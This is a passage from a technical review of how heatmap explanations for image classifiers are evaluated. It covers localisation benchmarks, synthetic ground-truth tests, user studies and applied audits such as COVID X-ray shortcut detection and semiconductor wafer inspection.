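The choice of score also reversed the ranking of two methods from Zhang and colleagues. The first, Excitation Backprop, sends the class signal backwards through positive weights only, which is equivalent to LRP's αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0. That rule tends to produce similar maps for different classes, and in one photograph the map for "elephant" also marked a zebra. The second, a contrastive version, subtracts the map for "not elephant", which cancels what the two maps have in common.

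The table gives percentages for one network, GoogleNet. In the difficult photographs, the object covers less than a quarter of the image and another kind of object is present.

| Method | Hits, all photographs | Hits, difficult photographs | Wrong boxes on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | Not tested |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 57.8 |
| Plain gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 41.6 |
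| Class activation map | 80.8 | 61.9 | 48.1 |
| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 38.7 |
| Contrastive version | 85.1 | 72.3 | 57.0 |

The contrastive version marks only the most distinctive part of an object, which helps with pointing to the object but not with outlining it. In the first row, pointing at the centre of every photograph did almost as well as LRP on the full set, so any location score is worth comparing with a simple guess.

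### Finding objects from labels alone

Drawing boxes around objects by hand is expensive, so researchers have tried to get them from classifiers trained only on image labels, a task called weakly supervised object localisation. Class activation maps became the standard starting point because they need no boxes in training, and a threshold turns each map into a box.

The maps often concentrate on a small part of the object, such as a duck's face. Later methods tried to spread them over more of the object by hiding patches of the images or erasing the strongest features during training. Between 2016 and 2019, the reported share of images with both the right label and a correct box rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on a bird dataset and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

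Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found that progress in weakly supervised localization was mostly an illusion. Researchers had used annotated boxes to choose their settings, sometimes on the test images, although the task should rely on image labels alone. Many had also used one fixed threshold, which favours methods whose map values happen to suit it.

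Choe and colleagues gave class activation mapping and five successors the same annotated images for tuning and 30 random trials each, then scored every method at its best threshold. The experiment covered three networks and three datasets and took about 9,000 hours of GPU time. The scores for ImageNet and the birds are percentages of correct boxes, and the score for OpenImages measures how well the map separates object pixels from background:

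| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Hide-and-Seek, the best successor on average | 63.4 | 70.7 | 57.8 |
| Fixed blob in the centre | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| Small model trained on the tuning images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

Hide-and-Seek's average gain over the original method was 0.2 points. The last row used only five to ten annotated images per class, so anyone with a few boxes would do better to train on them than to tune with them.

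Choe and colleagues originally scored each network at the stage of training where it located objects best. They later came to regard those peaks in performance as noise, and now recommend using the final stage.

Even the original method's score depends on bounding boxes. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) report in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that performance falls significantly when researchers choose the model using only labels and the threshold using only the image. Using automatically generated boxes restored performance to a level comparable to that achieved with manual boxes.

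### When the classifier uses the background

Some objects are impossible to outline from image labels alone, even with a perfect classifier. Suppose a patch of water indicates "duck" with a probability of 0.9, because most of the water in the training photographs has ducks on it, and a patch showing a duck's feet does so with a probability of only 0.6. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Choe and colleagues prove that a threshold can recover the object only if every part of the object is at least as strong evidence for the label as every part of the background.

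They suggest adding photographs of water without ducks. This would improve the boxes by changing what the classifier learns, but someone explaining the existing classifier needs a map that shows the water.

Location tests count a map as a mistake when it highlights something other than the named object. Zhang and colleagues describe two typical failures: the map for "sink" marked the tap, and the map for "skis" marked the poles. But taps and sinks usually appear together, so the classifier may have used the tap to identify the sink, in which case the map was right. In another photograph, the map for "father" fell mainly on the child, and the researchers treated this as a discovery about what the classifier had learned to associate with the word.

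There is plenty of evidence that classifiers use context. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) cites classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and labelled a green hillside "herd of sheep" when there were no sheep. Wang and colleagues' review of gradient methods cites a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Arras and colleagues add that IoU rewards maps that cover the whole object, although a classifier may need only part of it.

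### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The August 2026 benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* used both boxes and exact outlines. It tested 13 methods on ResNet-50, the standard transformer ViT-B/16 and six newer designs. All the tests used the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with pixel-level outlines. Each map explained the network's predicted class.

Boxes covered 59% of the image on average, so a random point landed inside one about 60% of the time. The outlines covered only 18%. The table gives percentages and includes VarGrad, the variance-based relative of SmoothGrad, for comparison:

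| Network | Grad-CAM: peak in box | Grad-CAM++: peak in box | Grad-CAM: energy in outline | VarGrad: energy in outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98 | 97 | 58 | 58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 93 | 49 | 56 | 40 |
| Swin-B | 100 | 100 | 51 | 39 |
| PVT-v2 | 84 | 88 | 43 | 53 |
| MaxViT-S | 100 | 80 | 60 | 44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 100 | 100 | 55 | 55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 70 | 44 | 39 | 54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 55 | 56 | 27 | 57 |
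| Chance | About 60 | About 60 | 18 | 18 |

On Swin-B, Grad-CAM had a perfect box score although about half of its map lay outside the object. This is partly because its 7 by 7 grid is too coarse to follow an outline. The benchmark computed the outline score for six gradient and class activation methods, and none put more than 60% of its energy on the object.

Grad-CAM did worst on the two EfficientViT networks. These use linear attention, which takes less computation than standard attention and lets every position draw on the whole image, so a cell of the last feature map may contain little information about the image patch at the same position. In a check on 20 images, the strength of the final features varied about half as much across the image in EfficientViT as in Swin-B.

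Alternatively, EfficientViT may rely on the background, and Grad-CAM may show this correctly. VarGrad's result makes this less likely, since it put 57% of its energy on the object in EfficientViT-B2, compared with 27% for Grad-CAM.

A method's rank on one network poorly predicted its rank on another. The average correlation between the networks' box-score rankings was 0.35, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. The true agreement may be somewhat higher, because eight of the 11 methods tested on ResNet-50 scored at least 92%, and small random differences can reorder scores that close together.

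The benchmark also measured stability, or how much each map changed when the image changed slightly. Lower scores are better. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.18 on ViT-B/16. In a second run with 100 images, its median on ViT-B/16 was 2.03, but one image scored 523. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a usable map for 78 of the 100 images.

The benchmark attributes this to the division in Grad-CAM++'s coefficients. The divisor usually stays close to 2 in networks with average pooling, but ViT-B/16 has no such pooling and its features can be negative, so the divisor can come close to zero and make the coefficient very large. Plain Grad-CAM avoids the division, but its score on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27 when the researchers used different code and a different target layer.

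Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, but its map is almost flat, so there is little in it to change. Its peak fell inside the box only 64% of the time.

The benchmark's main test of faithfulness, faithfulness correlation, alters random sets of pixels and checks whether sets with higher map values cause larger changes in the output. Average scores for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no evidence of a difference between methods (p = 0.57).

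The test's settings probably explain much of the null result. Each image had only 20 sets of 224 pixels, and each set covered less than half a percent of the image. Correlations computed from 20 unrelated pairs of numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the benchmark's scores varied between images by almost exactly that much. The null result therefore counts against this version of the test, and the benchmark limits its conclusion to these settings. A second faithfulness score was inconclusive and changed sign between networks.

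SmoothGrad took 21 milliseconds per map, Grad-CAM 27, Integrated Gradients 480, RISE 670, LIME 1,488 and occlusion 11,011. Small differences mean little, since SmoothGrad computes several gradients per map yet was measured as faster than a single plain gradient, which took 32 milliseconds. Slower methods rarely localised better. Occlusion had the best box score on EfficientViT-B1, at 96%, but SmoothGrad reached 92% in about one five-hundredth of the time.

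The benchmark can't separate the effect of a network's design from the effect of its size, because the networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters. Most results come from one random seed, with no breakdown by object type and no human judges. AttnLRP and rollout ran only on ViT-B/16, because the existing versions don't work with the newer designs. With only eight networks, the statistical tests could detect only large differences, such as SmoothGrad's lead over the plain gradient on the box score.

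All maps also went through the same processing, which made negative values positive. Evidence against a class therefore counted as energy, just like evidence for it. Grad-CAM has no negative values, so this may have affected its scores less than those of signed methods such as Integrated Gradients.

### Grids of photographs

The grid pointing game avoids the problem of context by making the whole photograph the target. Four photographs from different classes form a 2 by 2 grid, and the score is the share of the map's positive values that falls in the quarter showing the class being explained. A map that marks the water around a duck is not penalized, because the water is in the same quarter as the duck. A uniform map scores 0.25.

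Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, point out a remaining weakness. If two quarters show different breeds of dog, the second dog's fur may raise the score for the first breed, and a faithful map would then mark both dogs.

DiFull is a stricter test in which the network processes each quarter of the image separately, with a separate classifier for each. Each classifier's score depends only on its own quarter, so any credit given to the other three is certainly wrong. Two opposite quarters show the same class, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling that class.

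Grad-CAM failed this check because it averages the gradient over all positions. Suppose a feature map has a value of 4 in both matching quarters and 0 in the others, and the gradient is 1 in the first quarter and 0 elsewhere. The average gradient is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives both matching quarters 0.25 × 4 = 1. Multiplying the value at each position by its own gradient correctly gives 4 and 0.

This failure matters less for ordinary classifiers with average pooling. In those networks, two dogs in one picture both contribute to the score for "dog", so a map should mark both.

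Gradient methods were nearly perfect on DiFull, but this was almost guaranteed because a disconnected quarter has a gradient of zero. Even guided backpropagation passed. On the ordinary grid, the gradient methods' positive values were almost as likely to fall outside the correct quarter as inside it.

Much of Grad-CAM's advantage on the ordinary grid came from the layer where researchers usually apply it, the final one. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input there, both methods located the right quarter about as well as Grad-CAM. At early layers, Grad-CAM located it poorly. Comparing Grad-CAM at the final layer with Integrated Gradients at the pixels therefore mixes the quality of the method with the difficulty of the task.

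Blurring also improved pixel-level Integrated Gradients, which outperformed Grad-CAM on one network, VGG11, after the researchers blurred its maps with a window 257 pixels wide. That window is wider than a single photograph in the grid, so the result shows that the correct quarter had the larger total, but not which part of the photograph mattered. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't determine whether a map is correct within a quarter.

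### Synthetic scenes with known evidence

Artificial images give the experimenter more control. Arras and colleagues generated 10,000 scenes with three to ten coloured shapes on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and a good map should mark that sphere. The background is the same in every scene, so the network can't use it to work out the answer, and the experimenter can change the target by asking a different question about the same image.

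The CLEVR-XAI dataset has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones. Maps are scored on it with the energy score and rank accuracy. Rank accuracy is the share of the map's K highest-valued pixels that fall on the target, where K is the number of pixels the target covers. Neither score requires the map to fill the object's outline.

It can be unclear which objects a map should highlight. If a question asks about a tiny cyan sphere and the scene also contains a large one, the network has to examine both to find the tiny one. For complex questions, Arras and colleagues found no unique way to define the relevant objects, so they made three alternative sets and a fourth with every object in the scene.

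The comparison of ten explanation methods sometimes contradicted earlier studies, but its scores are best cases. Each is the best benchmark result found after trying ten ways of merging the colour channels into one map and several settings per method. A user without the correct answers couldn't choose settings this way.

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) test heatmaps on 50 artificial bird species they designed, each a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To measure how much a network relies on the beak, they draw the same bird without one and record how far the class score falls. They then compare this fall with the total that a heatmap assigns to the beak's pixels.

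Removing a part normally produces an image unlike the training data, but here the training set already includes incomplete birds. The network learns to give equal probability to every species that matches the remaining parts. Hesse and colleagues compare whole parts, so they can also test explanations that are not heatmaps, such as prototypes. They evaluated 24 combinations of network and explanation method.

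They acknowledge that the test treats each part as if the network processed it separately. Like occlusion, it can therefore undervalue evidence that appears twice, and a method that splits the credit between the two parts would not match the "ground truth".

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, simplified the birds to white silhouettes on black. Three species differed from others only in colour, which left 47. They tested six methods on a ResNet-50 using three scores. Similarity is the overlap between the map and the measured importance, with 1 as a perfect match. The ranking score shows how well the map separates important pixels from random ones, with 0.5 for a random map. Divergence measures how far the two distributions differ:

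| Method | Similarity (higher is better) | Ranking (higher is better) | Divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME was worst by the first score and best by the other two. Its superpixels separate the bird from the black background almost automatically, which helps with ranking even if LIME attributes most of the prediction to the wrong part of the bird. The differences in similarity are small compared with the variation between images (a standard deviation of about 0.43 for the gradient methods).

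The target may disadvantage some methods. It gives every pixel in a wing the same importance, but the information in a silhouette lies along its edge, so a map that correctly marked only the edge would lose points for leaving the inside dark.

A separate test on tables of numbers shows that the definition of importance can strongly affect which method scores best. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined a feature's importance as the change in output when its value fell by one small step, which measures sensitivity. The plain gradient also measures sensitivity, and it scored 0.980 for similarity, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.642. If they had defined importance as each feature's contribution relative to zero, the plain gradient would not have had this advantage.

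### From artificial images to photographs

Hesse and colleagues tested photographic backgrounds and textured bird parts, and found that their measurements hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore these additions. This suggests that visual clutter alone doesn't invalidate the results. But the clutter was unrelated to the species, so it couldn't help the networks identify them. In ordinary photographs the background can help, as water does in predicting "duck".

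The choice of network is another obstacle. If rankings correlate at only 0.35 between networks that process the same photographs, a ranking from a network trained on silhouettes or coloured shapes is unlikely to be reliable for a different network trained on photographs. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues likewise say that synthetic tests complement evaluation in real applications.

A specific fault with a known cause carries over to other networks and images better than a ranking of methods does. Grad-CAM's formula averages gradients, so it will mark unused copies of a feature in any network where position affects how the later layers use that feature. LIME's high ranking score depended on superpixels that could easily separate white from black, and superpixels are less likely to separate a brown bird from branches so easily in a photograph.

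### What a location score can rule out

Researchers use the share of a map that falls on an object for two opposite purposes. Location tests assume that the network used the object and treat the share as a measure of the map's quality. Researchers who use it to measure a network's reliance on context assume instead that the map is right. One number can't establish both:

| What the network used | Score of a faithful map | Score of an unfaithful map |
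|---|---|---|
| Mainly the object | High | High or low |
| Mainly the background | Low | High or low |

A high score rules out only the possibility that the map is faithful and the network used the background. The network may have used the object, or the method may favour objects regardless of what the network used. A low score rules out the possibility that the map is faithful and the network used the object, provided that the test doesn't also require the map to cover the whole object.

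Planted evidence helps separate the method's errors from the network's. In DiFull, the experimenter knows which quarters of the image had no influence, so any credit given to them must be the method's error. For an ordinary photograph, comparing several methods on the same network can provide a clue, as VarGrad did for EfficientViT, but methods can share a bias towards objects. To test more directly whether a classifier recognises ducks by the water around them, an experimenter can give it photographs of ducks on grass and of water without ducks.

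## Studies with people and reports from applied use

A heatmap can mark exactly the pixels a classifier used without helping the person looking at it. To test whether maps help, researchers give people a task that requires some understanding of the classifier, show maps to only some of them and compare the results. Whether the maps help depends heavily on the task.

### Predicting what the classifier will say

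Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its outputs. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's outputs, and half of the participants also saw LRP maps of those examples.

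Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). Both groups scored lower than the 71% they would have got by answering "yes" every time, since the network's output included the animal for 10 of the 14 photographs.

Participants were especially bad at predicting the network's mistakes. They expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%, because the researchers had included many of its errors. They correctly predicted 36.7% of its missed animals and 46.9% of its false alarms. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures, 43.8% and 49.2%, which seem to describe only the group with maps. If so, the maps helped almost only on photographs that the network got wrong, and even there people with maps predicted correctly less than half the time.

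The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 83.9% of those named by the map group were things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% in the group without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background or the colours. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast and lighting, which can affect a network but have no specific location in the image.

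In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a larger experiment with 1,150 participants recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants saw five training images with the network's answers and, in most groups, maps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps. One group saw no maps in training, and another saw maps of whatever stood out visually, made without the network.

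The table shows each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, so 1 means no benefit. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
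| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky classifier relied on snow and grass in the background. By the last round, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. For the foxes, where half of the network's answers were wrong, no method helped.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the fox maps failed because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. A viewer can guess the rule when a map highlights the snow, but a map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether the network responded to their shape, size or colour. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the two classes' highlighted regions looked alike. That correlation rests on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways, but it fits the earlier finding that two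 classifiers can produce almost identical maps while one uses shape and the other colour.

Faithfulness, as measured by the deletion test, had a weak and, if anything, negative relationship with usefulness. A developer who chose a method by its deletion score could therefore have chosen one of the less helpful maps.

### Deciding whether the classifier is right

In practice, people more often see a classifier's answer and have to decide whether to accept it. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave 320 lay users this task. Everyone saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score. Some users also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label. Others also saw either a map of the most eye-catching object,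 made without using the classifier, or the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

The network had mislabelled two thirds of the photographs, half of them because of deliberate, barely visible alterations. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions:

| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
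| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the similar photographs helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM did, and the three kinds of map did not differ significantly from one another. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or the similar photographs than with the confidence score alone. Most lay users can't tell many breeds apart, so they may have had no way of judging whether a highlighted muzzle supported the label.

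Maps seem more helpful when the results reflect how often each kind of unaltered photograph occurs in practice. A simple rule that accepted any ImageNet label above a fixed confidence level was right 80.8% of the time. Users who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and users with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. However, the map that ignored the classifier produced a gain of about the same size, so much of the benefit may have come from directing people to the object, which requires no explanation of the network. On dog breeds, people with or without heatmaps did worse than the simple rule.

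Nguyen and colleagues also found that pointing-game and box-overlap scores correlated poorly with how well people did. In a separate study with 11 AI experts, the similar photographs were again more useful than Grad-CAM.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared heatmaps with prototypes in studies with nearly 1,000 participants. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM and BagNet, and the prototypes came from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compares an image with one prototype after another along the branches of a decision tree. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence in the prediction. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

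In the other task, participants saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge. Participants chose correctly only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations therefore contained some information about which prediction was correct, but too little to catch most errors.

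Participants still valued the explanations. They said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

In the studies of prototype-based models, people's judgements of which image parts looked alike often differed from the networks' similarity scores, which makes "this looks like that" less informative than it sounds. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the test was unfair to these models because it sorted the prototypes by class and hid the similarity values, although many of the models use both together, and because it asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. Kim and colleagues did simplify the task for ProtoTree, which makes up to ten decisions per image. This number had overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants saw the model's earlier decisions and made only the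 last two themselves. The simplification weakens the test of the models' reasoning, but the need for it is also evidence that the full explanations are hard to use.

### Choosing the better classifier

The most favourable results come from the paper that introduced Grad-CAM. In that study, 54 online workers compared AlexNet with VGG-16, which was about 10 points more accurate on the photographs used. The workers saw only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, so the maps were their only clue. They rated the reliability of VGG-16 relative to AlexNet on a scale from −2 to 2.

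VGG-16's average rating was 1.00, or "slightly more reliable", with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. People therefore picked the better network from the maps alone, and Guided Grad-CAM, which depends more on the class, helped them somewhat more.

This is limited evidence of understanding. The experiment compared only one pair of networks, and workers could have given the same ratings because VGG-16's maps looked tidier. If tidier maps don't go with higher accuracy in other pairs, judging by tidiness could lead people to choose the worse network. A network that recognises horses by a source tag would also be a difficult test, because workers would have to realise that a neat map of the tag is a bad sign.

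In a related test, 43 workers looked at maps and named which of two objects in the photograph each map was meant to explain. They were right for 61.23% of Guided Grad-CAM maps, 53.33% of deconvolution maps and 44.44% of guided backpropagation maps, though guided backpropagation maps were more pleasing to look at than deconvolution maps.

### Why confidence can rise without accuracy

Müller's review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), combines 68 user studies of saliency maps. Some found benefits, but null effects were more frequent, and it was not uncommon for maps to worsen people's performance. Maps led people to assume that the AI was correct and to agree with it even when it was wrong or uncertain. Working with maps could also take considerable time and effort. The results varied widely with the task, the images and the people, so the number of null effects does not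 predict how a particular map will perform in a particular job.

A map can improve a decision only if it looks different when the classifier is wrong. Many maps don't, because a method will usually highlight something for any label, often the main object. In the earlier example, a photograph of a dog produced nearly the same map for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Seeing the dog highlighted gives a viewer the impression that the classifier has examined the evidence, even when the label is wrong.

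Suppose that a classifier is right about 70 of 100 images, and that people find the map convincing for 80% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The 60% matches the finding of Kim and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented. If people accept an answer whenever the map convinces them:

| | Map convinces, so they accept | Map doesn't convince, so they reject |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right (70) | 56, good decisions | 14, bad decisions |
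| Classifier wrong (30) | 18, bad decisions | 12, good decisions |

They make 68 good decisions, compared with 70 if they had accepted every answer without looking at a map. The map carries some information, since 76% of the cases with convincing maps are correct compared with 70% overall, but using it as a test means rejecting more right answers than wrong ones. People may also feel surer about all 74 cases with a convincing map.

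Maps don't always raise people's confidence. In the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, participants were about as confident with maps as without them, perhaps because they could tell that the task was hard.

More accurate maps may not solve the problem either. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled how correct an explanation was. The 200 participants saw artificial time series drawn as wavy lines, not images. The "AI" was a fixed rule that checked one short stretch of the line for a peak or a valley. A heatmap either covered that stretch completely or was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new lines.

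| Heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The two lowest levels were clearly worse than a fully correct map, but the drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A small gain in a faithfulness score may therefore make no difference to the user.

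Many participants performed near chance even with a perfect map. Of the 51 who saw one, 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, and only 14 could describe the rule. The map showed where to look but not that the shape there mattered, a difficulty similar to the one with the foxes.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. When the maps were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the maps were 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although their group performed barely better than chance. The exact percentages may not apply to photographs, where people can recognise objects without a map. The study also had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether a bad map is worse than none.

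### Model maps and human gaze

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared heatmaps from three kinds of network with eye-tracking recordings of where people looked. The networks were ResNet-50, a vision transformer and Vision Mamba, a newer design that scans image patches in sequence. None was trained on the gaze data.

The recordings were made under different conditions. For the birds, 25 non-experts studied a pair of similar species and then had three seconds to classify a photograph. For the chest X-rays, one radiologist read all 1,083 images. For the faces, 20 people looked at 120 photographs without being given a task.

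The match varied with the type of image. The table gives the average correlation between the map and the gaze:

| Network and method | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Vision transformer, LRP-based | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Vision Mamba, LRP-based | 0.13 | −0.01 | −0.11 |

Grad-CAM and Score-CAM gave quite different results on X-rays for the same ResNet-50, so the difference must come from the methods. The low values for Vision Mamba may likewise reflect the explanation method as much as the model's design.

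Stefani and colleagues also report that a closer match to gaze can come with lower accuracy. When they kept most of the transformer's weights fixed during training on X-rays, its similarity to the radiologist's gaze rose from 0.48 to 0.65, while its accuracy fell from 81.3% to 73.8%. The similarity score compares how two maps distribute their total brightness. The correlation with gaze fell from 0.16 to −0.04, so whether the match improved depends on the measure.

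A similarity score can be high simply because the gaze and the map are both spread out. For example, if the gaze is divided 30%, 20%, 30% and 20% across an image's four cells, and the map 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, the correlation is zero but the similarity score is about 0.99. Vision Mamba's X-ray maps also have a high similarity score, 0.82, and a correlation near zero. Stefani and colleagues conclude that these maps highlight the right region but rank the places within it badly. The scores could also mean that neither the map nor the gaze was concentrated in one place.

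People looked mostly at the nose and eyes of the faces, while ResNet-50's maps emphasised the mouth and cheeks. The network classified 96% of expressions correctly, so it may have made effective use of evidence from a different part of the face. Agreement with human gaze measures a map's plausibility, and a mismatch does not necessarily mean that the map or the network is faulty.

### Faults that heatmaps have helped to find

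The strongest argument for using heatmaps in practice is that they have exposed real faults. In the horse classifier studied by Lapuschkin and colleagues, the LRP maps highlighted the source tag, and removing or adding the tag confirmed that the network relied on it. These edits don't depend on LRP, so even someone who distrusts the method can accept the conclusion.

The Grad-CAM team used its maps to find gender bias in a classifier that told doctors from nurses. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was mislabelling female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training images, which came from a search engine, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The team added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, and accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The improvement supports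 the diagnosis of gender bias, although counting the men and women in the training set would have revealed the same imbalance.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. The heatmaps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Many of the positive and negative X-rays in the training data came from different sources, so such marks could reveal the source and, through it, the label.

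Two other kinds of test supported this reading. The networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and altering the suspicious features changed their predictions. The researchers add that testing at a new hospital isn't always enough, since a shortcut may happen to work there too. A map can help here because, unlike an accuracy figure, it can suggest which feature to alter.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) tested whether saliency maps mark the part of an X-ray that shows the disease. They compared maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions, and used a separate group of radiologists as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally located the disease best of the seven methods, but all of them did worse than the benchmark group, especially for small or irregularly shaped findings.

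The poor match is a good reason not to use these maps to show doctors where disease is. It doesn't establish what the networks relied on, because the comparison didn't involve changing the X-rays. As with other location tests, a poor match could come from a coarse map or from a network that used something besides the disease.

### An audit in industrial inspection

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) showed that a routine pairing of network and explanation method can fail badly. They trained four kinds of network to sort semiconductor wafer maps into nine classes, eight of them defect patterns. They used Grad-CAM to explain three of the networks and attention rollout for the fourth, a small vision transformer.

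For one convolutional network, Grad-CAM marked nearly the same upper-left area on every wafer, whatever the defect. For another, it usually marked an area in one of the lower corners. The correlation between the maps and the defective pixels was 0.04 for the first network and 0.02 for the second, compared with 0.32 for the transformer's rollout maps. Yet both convolutional networks were considerably more accurate than the transformer.

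An engineer who saw only one wafer, with a defect in the upper left, might have found the first network's map convincing. Viewing maps for several classes side by side, without the wafer underneath, showed that the highlighted blob barely changed. In the overlays, the wafer's own pattern had made the blob seem to follow the defects.

Jia and colleagues then ran a deletion test that set the highlighted pixels to zero, and repeated it with RISE maps and with blurring. Lower scores are better:

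| Network and usual method | Usual map, pixels set to zero | RISE map, pixels set to zero | Usual map, pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

RISE identified pixels that mattered in all four networks, so Grad-CAM's poor scores were mainly due to its maps, not to a lack of local evidence in the networks. But RISE has an advantage in this test, because both hide pixels by setting them to zero. When the test used blurring instead, ResNet18 replaced the transformer in first place. As in the breast MRI study, the ranking depended on how the test removed evidence.

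The results changed again on photographs of manufactured objects. Grad-CAM, whose maps were almost useless for wafers, beat RISE on the deletion test for the three networks it was applied to. Rollout's maps overlapped best with the outlined defects but had the worst deletion score of the four usual methods. Jia and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a heatmap with its test scores, a description of how pixels were removed and a comparison with a method such as RISE.

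### Flaws that nobody suspects

In the successful cases, someone recognised that a highlighted feature was suspicious. A source tag is easy to recognise once a map shows it. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help users who don't know what to look for. They planted artificial signals in training images, confirmed that the networks relied on them, and checked whether explanations revealed this reliance.

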